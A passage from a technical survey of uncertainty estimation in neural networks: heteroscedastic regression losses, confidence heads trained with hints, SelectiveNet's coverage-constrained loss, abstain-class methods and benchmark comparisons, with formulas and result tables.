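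*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates, while one trained with the loss above still fitted it poorly after 10 million. On a simulated sliding object, the loss led the network to neglect some data points by giving them a high variance. These were the most important points to fit because they recorded physical interactions.

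Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), with a stop-gradient on the multiplier. Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend 0.5. On the sliding object, this cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, close to the 0.0068 of a network trained only to predict the mean. On standard datasets, the improved loss was still often less accurate than the mean-only network, which was best or statistically tied for best on all 12, compared with 7 for β = 0.5 and 5 for the original loss.

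To avoid the same problem, Woo trains the main outputs alone for 55 passes through the data, then gradually introduces the uncertainty loss over another 25. The uncertainty head also has a lower learning rate than the other heads.

In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) set the stricter standard that adding the variance output should not make the mean less accurate. Setting β to 1 doesn't ensure this, because the variance output can still change the shared layers. They therefore multiply the mean's gradient by σ², which cancels the division by σ² in the original loss, and use a stop-gradient to keep the variance output from changing the shared layers. They prove that the mean then receives the same updates as in a network with no variance output.

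Classifiers most closely parallel the regression case when the confidence output enters the classification loss itself. In the hint objective, for example, lowering the confidence mixes more of the correct answer into the network's prediction. The combined loss above adds λL_conf without scaling L_class by c, so lowering the confidence can't reduce the classification loss on a wrong answer. The confidence loss can then disturb the classifier only through the feature and target paths, so the regression results probably overstate the danger.

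### Five degrees of sharing

The table assumes that the designer has also blocked any smooth target.

| Arrangement | Cost | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint training | One training run and a small head | The features can adapt to both tasks | The confidence loss may harm the classifier |
| Shared features behind a stop-gradient | One training run and a small head | The classifier learns as it would alone | The features may lack what the head needs, and the labels keep changing |
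| Frozen backbone | A short second stage of training | The labels stay fixed, and the head can learn from new data | The features may lack what the head needs |
| Copied backbone, then fine-tuned | About twice the computation per input | The head gets its own features, and the classifier stays the same | Many parameters learn from few errors |
| Separate network | Depends on its size | It works with a classifier that nobody can open or change | It may have to learn its features from scratch |

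*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses stop-gradients to keep the training of its confidence head from changing the rest of the network. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules, and the confidence head estimates the errors in a predicted structure. An ordinary training step only removes some noise from a structure, so it leaves no finished prediction to score. The developers therefore generate a complete structure with a shortened procedure, measure its errors and train the head on them.

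The two heads can also learn during the same run but from different data. In *Annealing Double-Head* (Guo, Draper and De Iorio, 2022), the second head reads the classifier's logits and outputs corrected class probabilities. After every k updates to the classifier, one update on held-out images changes only the second head's parameters. This head can therefore learn from the classifier's mistakes on images it wasn't trained on, before the classifier finishes training. With k = 70, this added 1.3% to the computation.

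For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 10.48% with ordinary training, 6.32% after temperature scaling and 2.52% with the second head. Rescaling the head's logits on a schedule during training reduced the error to 1.04%. Expected calibration error doesn't measure how well the head ranked right answers above wrong ones.

The main limit of a frozen backbone is that its features can't adapt to confidence estimation. Corbière and colleagues remove this limit by training a copy of the backbone, which starts with the classifier's features. The classifier keeps its own parameters, so training the copy can't change its predictions. However, every input needs a second pass through a full-sized network, which may rule out small devices.

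A separate network can be as small as Yu and Horng's, which reads only probabilities, or as large as the classifier. If it reads the raw input, it needs enough labelled examples to learn both what the images contain and where the classifier fails.

### Experiments on joint and separate training

Yu and Horng chose a separate network because they objected to an earlier design, ConfNet, which adds a layer that reads the classifier's sorted probabilities. ConfNet trains this layer and the classifier together so that confidence is low when the classification loss is high. Yu and Horng argue that this may damage the classifier, because it must both classify correctly and produce probabilities that indicate whether its answer is right. The mechanism is real, since it is the feature path running through the prediction head, but the objection alone doesn't establish how large the damage is. The objection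 is also weaker for a head that reads features, because the backbone could encode uncertainty in a feature that the prediction head ignores.

Lamaakal and colleagues trained their heads either together with the classifier, so that the heads could change its backbone, or afterwards on a frozen backbone. Training them afterwards kept at least 95% of the gain in monitoring that joint training achieved, and added 2.4% to the time for each pass through the data, compared with 8.3% for joint training. These heads predict activations, so the result may not carry over to a head trained on correctness labels. The comparison also concerns the quality of monitoring rather than the classifier's accuracy.

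They also tested a stop-gradient on the activations that the heads predict. It halved the variation between training runs without significantly changing the average results. They say this blocks gradients into the backbone, but their formula blocks only those through the target, so gradients can still reach the backbone through the earlier layer that each head reads.

Xu and Fan keep the classifier frozen and train a module attached to it, with one branch for noise in the data and another for the classifier's lack of knowledge. Training the branches together instead of separately raised the AUROC for detecting wrong diagnoses of glaucoma, an eye disease, from 0.863 to 0.870 for the noise branch and from 0.744 to 0.769 for the other. Because the classifier stays frozen throughout, the experiment doesn't test whether it should be trained jointly with the module.

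For detecting glaucoma images from an unfamiliar source, joint training raised the AUROC of the lack-of-knowledge branch from 0.771 to 0.877 but lowered that of the noise branch from 0.508, about chance, to 0.379. Xu and Fan conclude that the branches help each other, and most of their results support this. The experiment can't show whether a confidence head should share trainable features with a classifier, because the classifier was fixed in every arrangement.

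On this evidence, a stop-gradient or a frozen backbone is the safer starting point. In the one direct comparison, the measured loss from isolating the heads is small, and isolation protects the classifier's accuracy. A designer who wants joint training should be able to show that it improves either the classifier or the confidence score by more than the variation between runs.

### Checking that the classifier is isolated

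Stirn and colleagues' proof suggests a simple test of whether the confidence head is isolated. One can train the classifier twice with the same random seed and order of examples, once with the confidence head and once without it. The two classifiers should match apart from rounding. If they don't, something still connects the confidence head to the classifier.

Training the confidence head can change the classifier even with a stop-gradient in place. Dropout in the confidence head, which randomly switches off units during training, can use up random numbers and so change the ones the classifier gets. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages, can keep updating those averages in a supposedly frozen backbone unless the designer switches them to evaluation mode.

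The training procedure can also link heads that share no parameters. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) examines two such heads. They affected each other because the training code capped the size of their combined gradient, so a large gradient in one head shrank the updates to the other. The code also saved both heads after the same pass through the training data, the one with the lowest total validation loss. Training the heads separately changed the average calibration error by only 0.0008, but one head then finished in about 50 passes instead of 95. A designer can remove both links by capping each head's gradient separately and using the classifier's own validation loss to decide when to stop training it.

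## Training both heads together by letting the network pay for hints

In 2018, DeVries and Taylor published a method that puts the confidence output inside the classification loss, so the two heads have to train together. This lets the confidence head change the classifier, which stop-gradients and frozen backbones prevent, but it also means that nobody has to supply a training target for the confidence. They compare the method to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. Students who want a high score should ask for hints only on the questions they find hard, so the number of hints shows how unsure they were.

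### The hint objective

For each training image, the prediction head outputs a list of class probabilities p and the confidence head outputs a number c. The label y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Before computing the classification loss, the training code replaces p with a mixture of the prediction and the label:

p′ = c p + (1 − c) y.

The loss on one example is then

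L = −log p′_y − λ log c,

where p′_y is the mixed probability of the true class. The second term is the charge for the hint, and λ sets the price.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a 0.5 probability of being a cat, and the confidence is 0.8. The mixed probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the classification loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the hint is only 0.02, so the hint lowers the total loss. At a confidence of 1, there is no hint and no penalty, so training is the same as for an ordinary classifier. As the confidence approaches 0, the mixture approaches the label and the penalty grows without limit.

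The mixing happens only during training. A deployed system has no label to mix in, so it takes its prediction from p and reports c next to it.

### The confidence that minimises the loss

Let q be the true class probability, p_y. The mixed probability is then cq + 1 − c, or 1 − c(1 − q), and the loss as a function of c is

L(c) = −log(1 − c(1 − q)) − λ log c.

Its derivative is (1 − q)/(1 − c(1 − q)) − λ/c. Both terms of the loss curve upwards, so the loss has a single minimum where the derivative is zero:

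c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − q)), capped at 1.

The examples below use λ = 0.1, the default in Nielsen's *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*, a public implementation. The best confidence is then about 0.91 at q = 0.9, 0.18 at q = 0.5 and 0.10 at q = 0.1.

Substituting this c back into the mixture gives a mixed probability of 1/(1 + λ), or 0.91, regardless of q. The best hint is therefore just large enough to raise the true class's probability to this level. If q is already above it, the best confidence is 1. The formula never gives a confidence below λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.09 here.

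The best c rises with q, the probability the network assigns to the true class, so the objective indirectly trains the confidence head to estimate q. Corbière and colleagues later used this probability as a direct target.

### One confidence for several possible labels

The formula treats q as known, but the confidence head receives only the input. It has to give identical images the same confidence even when their labels differ, so training settles on the value with the lowest average loss.

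Suppose that digits smudged in a certain way are 1s in 90% of cases and 7s in the rest, and that a classifier correctly gives "1" a probability of 0.9. The loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.91 when the label is 1 and 0.10 when it is 7. The single value that minimises the average loss is about 0.42, but the classifier is right on 90% of these digits, so the confidence is far from calibrated.

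The classifier's probability is unlikely to stay at 0.9, however, because hints make errors cheap. If the classifier gives "1" a probability of 1 and is wrong on a share e of these digits, the average loss is −e log(1 − c) − λ log c. Its minimum is at

c = λ/(λ + e),

which is 0.5 for an error rate of 10%. The average loss is then 0.139, compared with 0.173 for the classifier that gave the accurate probability of 0.9. For two classes and λ = 0.1, this extreme solution has the lowest possible loss at any error rate up to 45%, provided that every example gets a hint and both heads can output any value.

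In this idealised case, the confidence ranks inputs correctly by their error rate, but the classifier's probabilities no longer reflect any uncertainty. So a confidence head trained this way could easily outperform the softmax response of the same network. A fair comparison needs the softmax response of a classifier trained without hints.

### How hints weaken the classifier's training

The gradient of the hint loss with respect to q is −c/(1 − c(1 − q)). At the best confidence this simplifies to −λ/(1 − q), compared with −1/q in ordinary training. A more negative gradient pushes the network harder towards the right answer.

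| True class probability q | Best confidence | Gradient in ordinary training | Gradient with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | −1.11 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | −2.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −10.00 | −0.11 |

With hints, easy examples affect the classifier's training almost as much as before, but the hardest example in the table loses about 99% of its influence. The examples the classifier gets most wrong now have the least effect on its training, although they have the most effect in ordinary training.

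A stop-gradient at the confidence head's input doesn't prevent this, because c multiplies the classifier's own gradient. In regression networks, a high predicted variance shrinks the gradient for the mean in the same way.

Weaker gradients on hard examples can be useful. With λ = 0.1 and the best confidence, the loss on one example can't exceed about 0.34, however wrong the classifier is. The ordinary loss has no such limit and is already 4.6 at q = 0.01. DeVries and Taylor describe the method as a very strong regulariser that makes the network ignore outliers and noisy regions of the data. The danger is that the network may also ignore difficult but correctly labelled images, which may look just like noise early in training.

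### Three failures and their remedies

DeVries and Taylor found that the plain objective failed in three ways. First, the confidence often drifted to 1 on every example as training went on. This happens because the formula gives a best confidence of 1 once the true class probability is high enough (above 0.91 for λ = 0.1), and a large network soon reaches that level on most of its training images.

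To fix this, they set a budget β for the average of −log c. After each update, the training code raises λ if the average is above β and lowers it if the average is below. They used β = 0.3 and reported that values between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference to the detection of out-of-distribution images.

The budget also sets the general level of the confidence scores. If a network uses a budget of 0.3 evenly on 10% of its training images and gives the rest a confidence of 1, the doubtful images get a confidence of e^(−3), or 0.05. If it uses the same budget on 30% of them, they get 0.37. A score of 0.37 therefore doesn't mean a 37% chance of being right. DeVries and Taylor chose the budget so that the best cutoff would be near 0.5, which they considered intuitive for users.

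The weak gradients cause the second failure, in which the network sometimes gave low confidence on difficult examples instead of learning a complex boundary between the classes. DeVries and Taylor therefore give hints on only half of each batch. The classifier gets its ordinary gradient on the other half, so at q = 0.1 the average gradient is about −5 instead of −0.11. This also rules out the extreme solution for the smudged digits, because giving a possible label zero probability leads to infinite loss when there is no hint.

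The third failure occurs when a large network learns to classify every training image correctly. The confidence head then has no errors to learn from, and DeVries and Taylor saw it give low scores to images that should have been easy. The budget probably contributes to this. If every training image has a true class probability of 0.99, the code keeps lowering λ until the average of −log c reaches 0.3. By the formula, this happens when λ is about 0.0075, and every image then has a confidence of 0.74 even though the network classifies them all correctly.

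They dealt with this by making the training images harder to classify. Besides random cropping and flipping, they used Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image. They suggest that stopping training early might help too.

Published code does not always include these remedies. The loss in *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.conf*, from the out-of-distribution detection library pytorch-ood, uses a fixed penalty weight and has neither the budget nor the half-batch rule. It also sums the classification loss over the batch but averages the penalty, so the effective λ per example is the chosen weight divided by the batch size. With the default weight of 1 and a batch of 128, λ is effectively 0.008. At q = 0.9, the best confidence is then 0.08 rather than 0.91, and the classifier's gradient shrinks from −1.11 to −0.08.

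### The original experiments

DeVries and Taylor first tested the method on an artificial problem with two inputs. The two classes form an XOR pattern, with each class in two diagonally opposite corners of a square. They made several sets of 500 training points with increasing noise and trained a small network on each for 30 passes, with a budget of 0.3. The confidence was low where the classes overlapped and high where only one class appeared. The lowest confidence rose as the noise increased, as expected when a fixed budget has to cover more doubtful points. They judged the results by inspecting maps of the confidence, so the test doesn't measure how well the scores rank errors.

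DeVries and Taylor's main experiments, also from 2018, used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten digit classes. They trained three types of network on each dataset, five times with a confidence head and five times without. All the networks used the same augmentation, including Cutout. The out-of-distribution images came from three other collections of photographs, some cropped and some shrunk to the same size.

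The table gives results for all these photographs together, and lower numbers are better throughout. The middle columns show the share of out-of-distribution images the system wrongly accepted at a cutoff that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The softmax response came from the networks without a confidence head.

| Training data and network | Wrongly accepted, softmax response | Wrongly accepted, confidence head | Classification error without head | Classification error with head |
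|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, DenseNet | 12.2% | 4.2% | 2.89% | 2.77% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 15.7% | 5.3% | 2.77% | 2.66% |
| SVHN, VGG13 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 3.05% | 2.98% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 4.17% | 4.39% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 3.25% | 3.46% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 5.28% | 5.44% |

The confidence head did better in every row. With the half-batch rule and strong augmentation, adding it changed the classification error by at most about 0.2 percentage points, and DeVries and Taylor conclude that it neither harms nor significantly improves the classifier. All three networks made slightly fewer errors on house numbers and slightly more on CIFAR-10.

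The softmax response is a fair baseline because it comes from separately trained networks, but the comparison doesn't show where the gain comes from. Training with hints changes the backbone as well as adding a confidence score. DeVries and Taylor don't report the softmax response of the networks trained with hints, so some of the improvement could come from different features rather than the score.

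They also compared the method with ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters each image to raise the softmax response. For this test, they altered images in a similar way to raise the confidence. The confidence head wrongly accepted fewer images than ODIN in five of the six settings. The exception was DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where it wrongly accepted 16.2% of images and ODIN 7.8%. For both methods, they chose the size of the alteration using 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution dataset, so these results depend on already having examples of the unfamiliar images.

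A designer without such examples still has to choose a cutoff. DeVries and Taylor proposed substituting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, and tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured the average of two error rates, for rejecting familiar images and for accepting unfamiliar ones. With the substitute images, the confidence head's average error rose from 10.9% to 12.7% for DenseNet, from 9.7% to 10.6% for WideResNet and from 9.1% to 10.8% for VGG13. Its error was still lower than the softmax response's on WideResNet and VGG13, but higher on DenseNet, where the softmax response had an error of 11.8%.

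These results are old. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) included networks trained with hints in a later benchmark, reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, and found that other scores, computed from logits or features, were generally the strongest on unfamiliar images.

### Results outside image classification

The method did much worse in a test on human movement. Bayer, Münch and Arens (2020), in *Image-based OoD-Detector Principles on Graph-based Input Data in Human Action Recognition*, trained networks to recognise actions from the positions of a person's joints. They trained 32 networks with a budget of 0.3, each with one of 32 actions left out. Their average accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for ordinary networks.

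The confidence head detected the action left out of training about as well as the softmax response did, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.77. On recordings from a different dataset, the confidence head's AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, while the softmax response reached 0.88.

The weak gradients on hard examples could explain the drop in accuracy, especially since Bayer and colleagues describe the budget but don't mention limiting hints to half of each batch. But the networks with a confidence head were also trained with twice the batch size and a different learning-rate schedule, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the hints. It does show that a small side effect on CIFAR-10 doesn't guarantee a small one on other data.

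To remove this risk, a designer can compute two losses. The ordinary classification loss trains the classifier on p, and the hint loss uses the same p with a stop-gradient applied. If the confidence head's input also has a stop-gradient, hints can't change the classifier at all, but the shared features lose any benefit they might have gained from training with hints.

Machine translation needed more changes to the method. A translation network chooses one word at a time from a vocabulary of thousands, so each word can have its own confidence. In *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) kept the hint objective and the half-batch rule, but found that giving hints early in training badly hurt the translations. They replaced the budget with a penalty weight that starts at 30 and falls exponentially. By the formula above, a weight of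 30 keeps the best confidence above 0.96 even when the network gives the right word almost no probability. In their longer runs of 150,000 updates, the weight ends at about 1.07, so the best confidence can fall to about 0.52.

They also moved the confidence head's input from the top layer of the decoder, the part that writes the translation, to an average of its three lowest layers. They argue that the top layer is overburdened when both heads use it. With a shared top layer, the English–German network scored 27.31 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it considered four candidate translations at a time. With a hundred candidates, its score fell to 25.6, whereas the ordinary network's score rose by 0.5. The harm could have gone unnoticed at the usual setting of four.

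With these changes, the confidence helped find mistakes. Two graduate students marked each word in 250 translations from Chinese as acceptable or wrong. The confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 for separating acceptable words from wrong ones, compared with 0.73 for the largest word probability. Averaging repeated runs with random units switched off did about as well, at 0.87, but needed much more computation. These results cover only one pair of languages, but they are better evidence for error detection than the original image experiments, which concentrated on unfamiliar inputs.

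A recent industrial system keeps the second output but drops the hints. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, predict the nitrogen oxides that gas turbines emit. They credit DeVries and Taylor as the inspiration for their confidence head, which trains together with the rest of the network. Its target is

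c* = e^(−error/τ),

where the error is the distance between the predicted and measured emissions and τ is 5 in the original units. A perfect prediction has a target of 1, and an error of 5 has a target of 0.37. Since the target doesn't depend on c, the head can't lower its loss by giving every prediction a low confidence, and the method needs neither a budget nor a price for hints. But the target varies smoothly with the prediction, so the confidence loss can change the predictions through it unless the designer adds a stop-gradient, which Potts and colleagues don't mention.

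On data from the one turbine with emissions measurements, the average error was 0.202 over all predictions, 0.117 over the most confident half and 0.070 over the most confident tenth. The confidence head therefore ranks predictions well on this turbine. The system is also meant for 56 other turbines, where the average confidence was lower. Those turbines have no emissions measurements, so nobody can yet check whether the ranking holds there.

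## Training both heads together to accept a set share of inputs

The hint objective does not directly control how many inputs the system will answer. If a hospital's radiologists can check 30% of its scans, the software should answer the other 70% with as few errors as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv built this kind of requirement into the training of SelectiveNet. The designer chooses a target coverage, which is the share of inputs the network should answer, and the two heads learn together to do well on that share.

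Geifman and El-Yaniv motivate the idea with an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. A network might likewise do better if it could neglect the images it will reject.

### The selective loss

SelectiveNet adds two heads to an ordinary classifier. The selection head, a confidence head, outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the system answers when g is above a cutoff. The auxiliary head is a second classifier used only during training.

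Let ℓ be the classification loss on an image. The selective loss is the average of ℓ weighted by g:

R = Σ gℓ / Σ g.

On its own, this loss would favour accepting only the easiest image. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore add a penalty when the average of g, written φ, is below the target coverage c:

penalty = λ max(0, c − φ)², with λ = 32.

Here is a batch of four images with a target coverage of 0.7.

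| Image | Classification loss ℓ | Selection value g | gℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| Sum | | 2.25 | 0.945 |

The selective loss is 0.945/2.25 = 0.42. Coverage is 2.25/4 = 0.5625, so the penalty is 32 × 0.1375² = 0.605 and the total loss is 1.025. Raising the third selection value to 0.85 brings coverage to exactly 0.7 and removes the penalty. The selective loss rises to 0.632, which is now the total. Raising the fourth value to 0.65 instead would also meet the target, but the total would be 0.770. Accepting the easier of the two doubtful images gives the lower total loss, and this is how the selection head learns to rank them.

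The derivative of the selective loss R with respect to one image's selection value g is (ℓ − R)/Σg, where ℓ is that image's loss. Apart from the penalty, training therefore raises g on images whose loss is below R and lowers it on the rest. If the losses stayed fixed, the best solution would set g to 1 for the images with the lowest losses and 0 for those with the highest, with at most a few values in between. So a g of 0.9 doesn't mean the prediction has a 90% chance of being right.

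### Why the network needs an auxiliary head

The selection values also change how the classifier learns. In ordinary training, each of the four images has a weight of 0.25. With the original selection values, their weights in the selective loss are 0.42, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.04, so the hardest image has less than a fifth of its usual weight. As with the hint objective, a stop-gradient at the selection head's input wouldn't prevent this.

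Early in training, a low loss may be little more than luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that without an auxiliary head the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the training images before it had learned accurate low-level features, and would overfit the wrong subset. The auxiliary head learns the same classes with an ordinary loss on every image. The full objective is

α(R + penalty) + (1 − α)L_aux,

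where L_aux is the auxiliary head's average loss. They set α to 0.5 without tuning it, so the auxiliary head always sends half of the ordinary training signal to the backbone, even for images that the selection head rejects. They also warn that a very small α gives poor selective risk. By their formula, a small α puts nearly all the weight on the auxiliary head, so too much ordinary training seems to hurt as well.

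### Results and missed targets

On CIFAR-10, at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for the softmax response of an ordinary classifier, or about 69 errors versus 84 in 8,000 answers. On photographs of cats and dogs, the error rates were 0.35% and 0.68%, respectively. The method also works for regression, where softmax response is not available.

Geifman and El-Yaniv list the same full-coverage error on CIFAR-10, 6.79%, for every method, so their comparison can't show whether joint training improved the classifier, the ranking or both.

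A separate network was trained for each target coverage and then tested at the other coverages too. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error of 0.79%, slightly lower than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, its error was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%. A target close to the desired coverage therefore seems to be enough, so these results support training for a specific coverage less strongly than the exam analogy suggests.

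The trained networks didn't accept the target share of new images. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each system accepted. SelectiveNet used a cutoff of 0.5, and Geifman and El-Yaniv used the training images to choose the cutoff for the softmax response.

| Target coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.2% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 87.7% |
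| 95% | 82.3% | 91.0% |

The softmax response always accepted too few images, probably because networks are more confident on their training images, which makes the cutoff too strict. SelectiveNet accepted too many at low targets and too few at high ones. Its objective allows some of this mismatch because it has no penalty for exceeding the target and controls the average of g rather than the share of images above 0.5. In the example batch, after the third value rises to 0.85, the average is 0.70, but three of the four images pass the cutoff.

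The remedy is to collect new images, score them and move the cutoff until the right share passes. This needs no labels, and its statistical guarantee tightens as the number of images grows. Geifman and El-Yaniv recalibrated SelectiveNet this way before measuring the error rates above. The same step works for any score, so hitting a coverage target isn't a reason to prefer SelectiveNet.

### An extra class for abstaining

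A network can also learn to abstain without a separate head. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add one more class to the prediction head, which stands for "no answer". No training image has this label, so the loss has to make the class useful. If p_y is the true class probability and p_0 the probability of abstaining, the loss is

−log(p_y + p_0/o).

The idea comes from betting on horses. A gambler gets o times the money bet on the winner and keeps any money not bet. For o = 2, p_y = 0.3 and p_0 = 0.5, the sum p_y + p_0/o is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60, compared with 1.20 if the network got no credit for abstaining. The payoff o has to lie between 1 and the number of classes, because the best strategy is never to bet if o is lower and always to bet everything if it is higher.

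The best split between betting and abstaining follows from the class probabilities. Suppose o is 2 and the likeliest class has a true probability q above one half. An optimal network assigns probability 2q − 1 to that class and 2(1 − q) to abstaining. The probability of abstaining is therefore 0.2 when q is 0.9 and 0.8 when q is 0.6. In this range, the abstain class ranks inputs exactly as accurate class probabilities would. Liu and colleagues say that one can calculate the optimal rejection score without training a network to produce it. They think the main benefit of their loss is that the backbone learns better features.

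Unlike a separate head's output, an abstain class limits the probabilities of the other classes. If the abstain class has a probability of 0.7, no other class can exceed 0.3. The loss also doesn't depend on coverage, so one trained network can be used at every coverage level.

Training can go wrong at the start. With ten classes, an untrained network is right about 10% of the time, but with a payoff of 2.2, betting on a class is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 1/2.2, or about 45%. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with a payoff below 6.3 abstained on every input. They avoided this by using the ordinary classification loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

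The payoff stays the same for every image throughout training. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, instead let the network's own record on each training image decide how strongly to encourage abstention. Their loss for an image is

−t log p_y − (1 − t) log p_0.

The weight t starts at 1, which gives the ordinary loss, and later becomes a running average of the true class probability. If the average keeps 90% of its old value on each pass and the network keeps giving the true class a probability of 0.2, t falls to 0.48 after ten passes. By then the abstain class has slightly more weight than the label, so training pushes the network less strongly to memorise an image that it can't otherwise fit.

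Huang and colleagues compiled results for CIFAR-10, taking those for earlier methods from the original publications. The table shows error rates among the accepted images.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
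| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

Both abstain-class methods make fewer errors even at full coverage, when they reject no inputs. Some of their advantage at 80% coverage must therefore come from a better classifier rather than a better ranking of inputs.

### Discarding the selection head

*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) separates the two effects with an experiment. The researchers trained SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training in the usual way. They then ignored SelectiveNet's selection head, and for the other two methods they removed the abstain class and recomputed the softmax over the real classes. In all three cases, they ranked the images by softmax response. The predicted classes stay the same, so any change in selective risk comes from the ranking.

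They used ImageNet100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, because error rates on CIFAR-10 are too low to show a clear difference between the methods. At full coverage, the ordinary classifier classified 85.68% of the images correctly, SelectiveNet 86.23%, Self-Adaptive Training 86.40% and Deep Gamblers 86.51%. The table shows error rates at each coverage level, averaged over three training runs.

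| Network | Score | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | softmax response | 14.32% | 8.96% | 4.99% | 2.83% | 1.08% |
| SelectiveNet | selection head | 13.77% | 9.44% | 6.00% | 3.38% | 1.05% |
| SelectiveNet | softmax response | 13.77% | 7.89% | 4.47% | 2.21% | 0.85% |
| Deep Gamblers | abstain class | 13.49% | 8.42% | 5.21% | 3.30% | 1.55% |
| Deep Gamblers | softmax response | 13.49% | 8.11% | 4.52% | 2.58% | 1.31% |
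| Self-Adaptive Training | abstain class | 13.58% | 8.80% | 5.20% | 2.71% | 1.18% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | softmax response | 13.58% | 8.04% | 4.46% | 2.33% | 0.88% |

The softmax response beat the learned score for all three networks at every coverage level below 100% in the table. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet with its selection head had an error of 6.00%, worse than the 4.99% of an ordinary classifier with no second head. Joint training had improved the network, since its softmax response gave an error of 4.47%, but using the selection head instead more than cancelled that improvement.

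The researchers conclude that these training methods work because they regularise the classifier, and that the selection should come from the classifier itself. A selection head adds its own parameters, which give the system another way to fail on new images. The researchers show photographs that SelectiveNet accepted although its classifier was unsure and wrong, and others that it rejected although its classifier was confident and right. The cutoff for 80% coverage was 0.93, which fits the selective loss's tendency to push values towards 0 and 1.

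SelectiveNet also failed when the target coverage was very low. Networks trained for 20% coverage had an error rate of 49%, and those trained for 10% had an error rate of 99%, the same as random guessing among a hundred classes. Changing the score hardly helped, because the classifier had failed. The researchers suspect that a low target lets the network ignore most training images with little penalty. If so, giving the auxiliary head half the weight was enough to train the backbone but not the prediction head, which learns only from the selective loss.

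The result doesn't hold everywhere. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, the abstain class of Deep Gamblers had an error of 0.30%, against 0.43% for the softmax response, a difference of nine errors in 7,000 answers. More importantly, the experiment only covers scores trained alongside the classifier on the same images. It doesn't test a head trained afterwards on images where the finished classifier makes mistakes. Such a head could add information, according to the theory of loss prediction.

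### An independent benchmark

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data, in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They set every cutoff on held-out data. To compare results across easy and hard datasets, they divided each method's selective risk by the risk of always guessing the most common class.

An ensemble that ranked inputs by its average softmax response had the lowest average errors, followed by a single ordinary network that used its plain softmax response. On datasets with more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error at 70% coverage was about 0.117 and the single network's was about 0.127. Most differences between methods were small, though, and between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied for best at each coverage level. The benchmark results therefore don't suggest that using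 SelectiveNet would greatly increase error, but they don't justify the extra work of training it either.

A selective classifier can reach its target coverage by rejecting one class much more often than the others. Pugnana and colleagues examined this on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the cases SelectiveNet accepted was 0.375 times its share of the full data, the lowest ratio of any method. At that ratio, if 20% of a hospital's scans showed a disease, only 7.5% of the accepted scans would. Deep Gamblers had the next lowest ratio, 0.41, and 11 of the 18 methods fell below 0.5. The hospital may be happy to send most of the diseased patients to a radiologist, but it should measure the error rate on the few diseased patients whose scans the software accepts, because a low overall error could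 hide many missed cases.

### Training the selection head to follow the softmax response

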